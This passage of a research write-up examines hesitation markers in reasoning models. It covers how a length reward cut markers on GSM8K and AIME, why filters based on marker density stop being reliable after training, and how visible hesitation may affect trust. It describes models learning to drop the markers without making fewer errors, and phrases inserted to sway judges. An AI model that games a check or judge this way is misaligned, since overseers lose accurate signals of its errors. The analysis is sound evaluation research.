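
The length reward in the REA-RL experiment depended only on length and correctness, but it reduced markers on GSM8K from one per 105 tokens to one per 814. On AIME 2024, they fell only from one per 85 to one per 99. Deng and colleagues think the model kept reflecting on hard problems because it needed to reflect to earn the reward for right answers. The disappearance of "wait" in the transplant experiment was also unintended.

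Drift like this can remove useful work along with the words. In one GSM8K example, the model trained with the length reward used only 103 thinking tokens, never reflected, and made a mistake. But its GSM8K solutions had shrunk to about a third of their original length, so the lost accuracy can't be attributed to missing checks alone.

If someone deliberately inserts phrases to sway a judge, a developer can remove them or change how the judge compares answers. But if training has unintentionally caused the model's use of the phrases to drift, the developer has to change the reward, or at least measure how often the model still catches planted errors.

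### Choosing solutions by their markers

Park and colleagues selected solutions with a low density of hesitation words. A filter like this can work as long as the model isn't trained to pass it. If a developer trains a model on the selected solutions, the model can learn to leave out the words without making fewer mistakes.

Even training for another purpose can make the filter unreliable. After training with the length reward, the REA-RL model wrote far fewer markers on GSM8K and was 5.7 points less accurate. A threshold set on the original model would have passed many more of the new model's solutions, even though more of them were wrong.

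The threshold doesn't carry over between models either, since marker density separated right from wrong solutions in some of Park's models but hardly at all in others. Anyone using marker density to select solutions or stop them early would need to test it on each model, using problems with known answers, and test it again after further training.

### Whether people trust visible hesitation

DeepSeek warned that R1's conversational style could lead users to trust it too much, but this warning was not a measured result. The experiments on judges tested language models, and people may react differently. A reader could take "Wait, let me double-check" as a sign of care and trust the answer more, or as a sign of doubt and trust it less.

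To test whether the phrases mislead readers, researchers could show people the same solutions with and without them, and make half of the answers wrong. If the phrases raised trust in right and wrong answers equally, they would mislead readers. If they raised trust mainly in right answers, they would help readers tell the two apart. That second result would apply only to models that use the phrases in the same way as the one tested.
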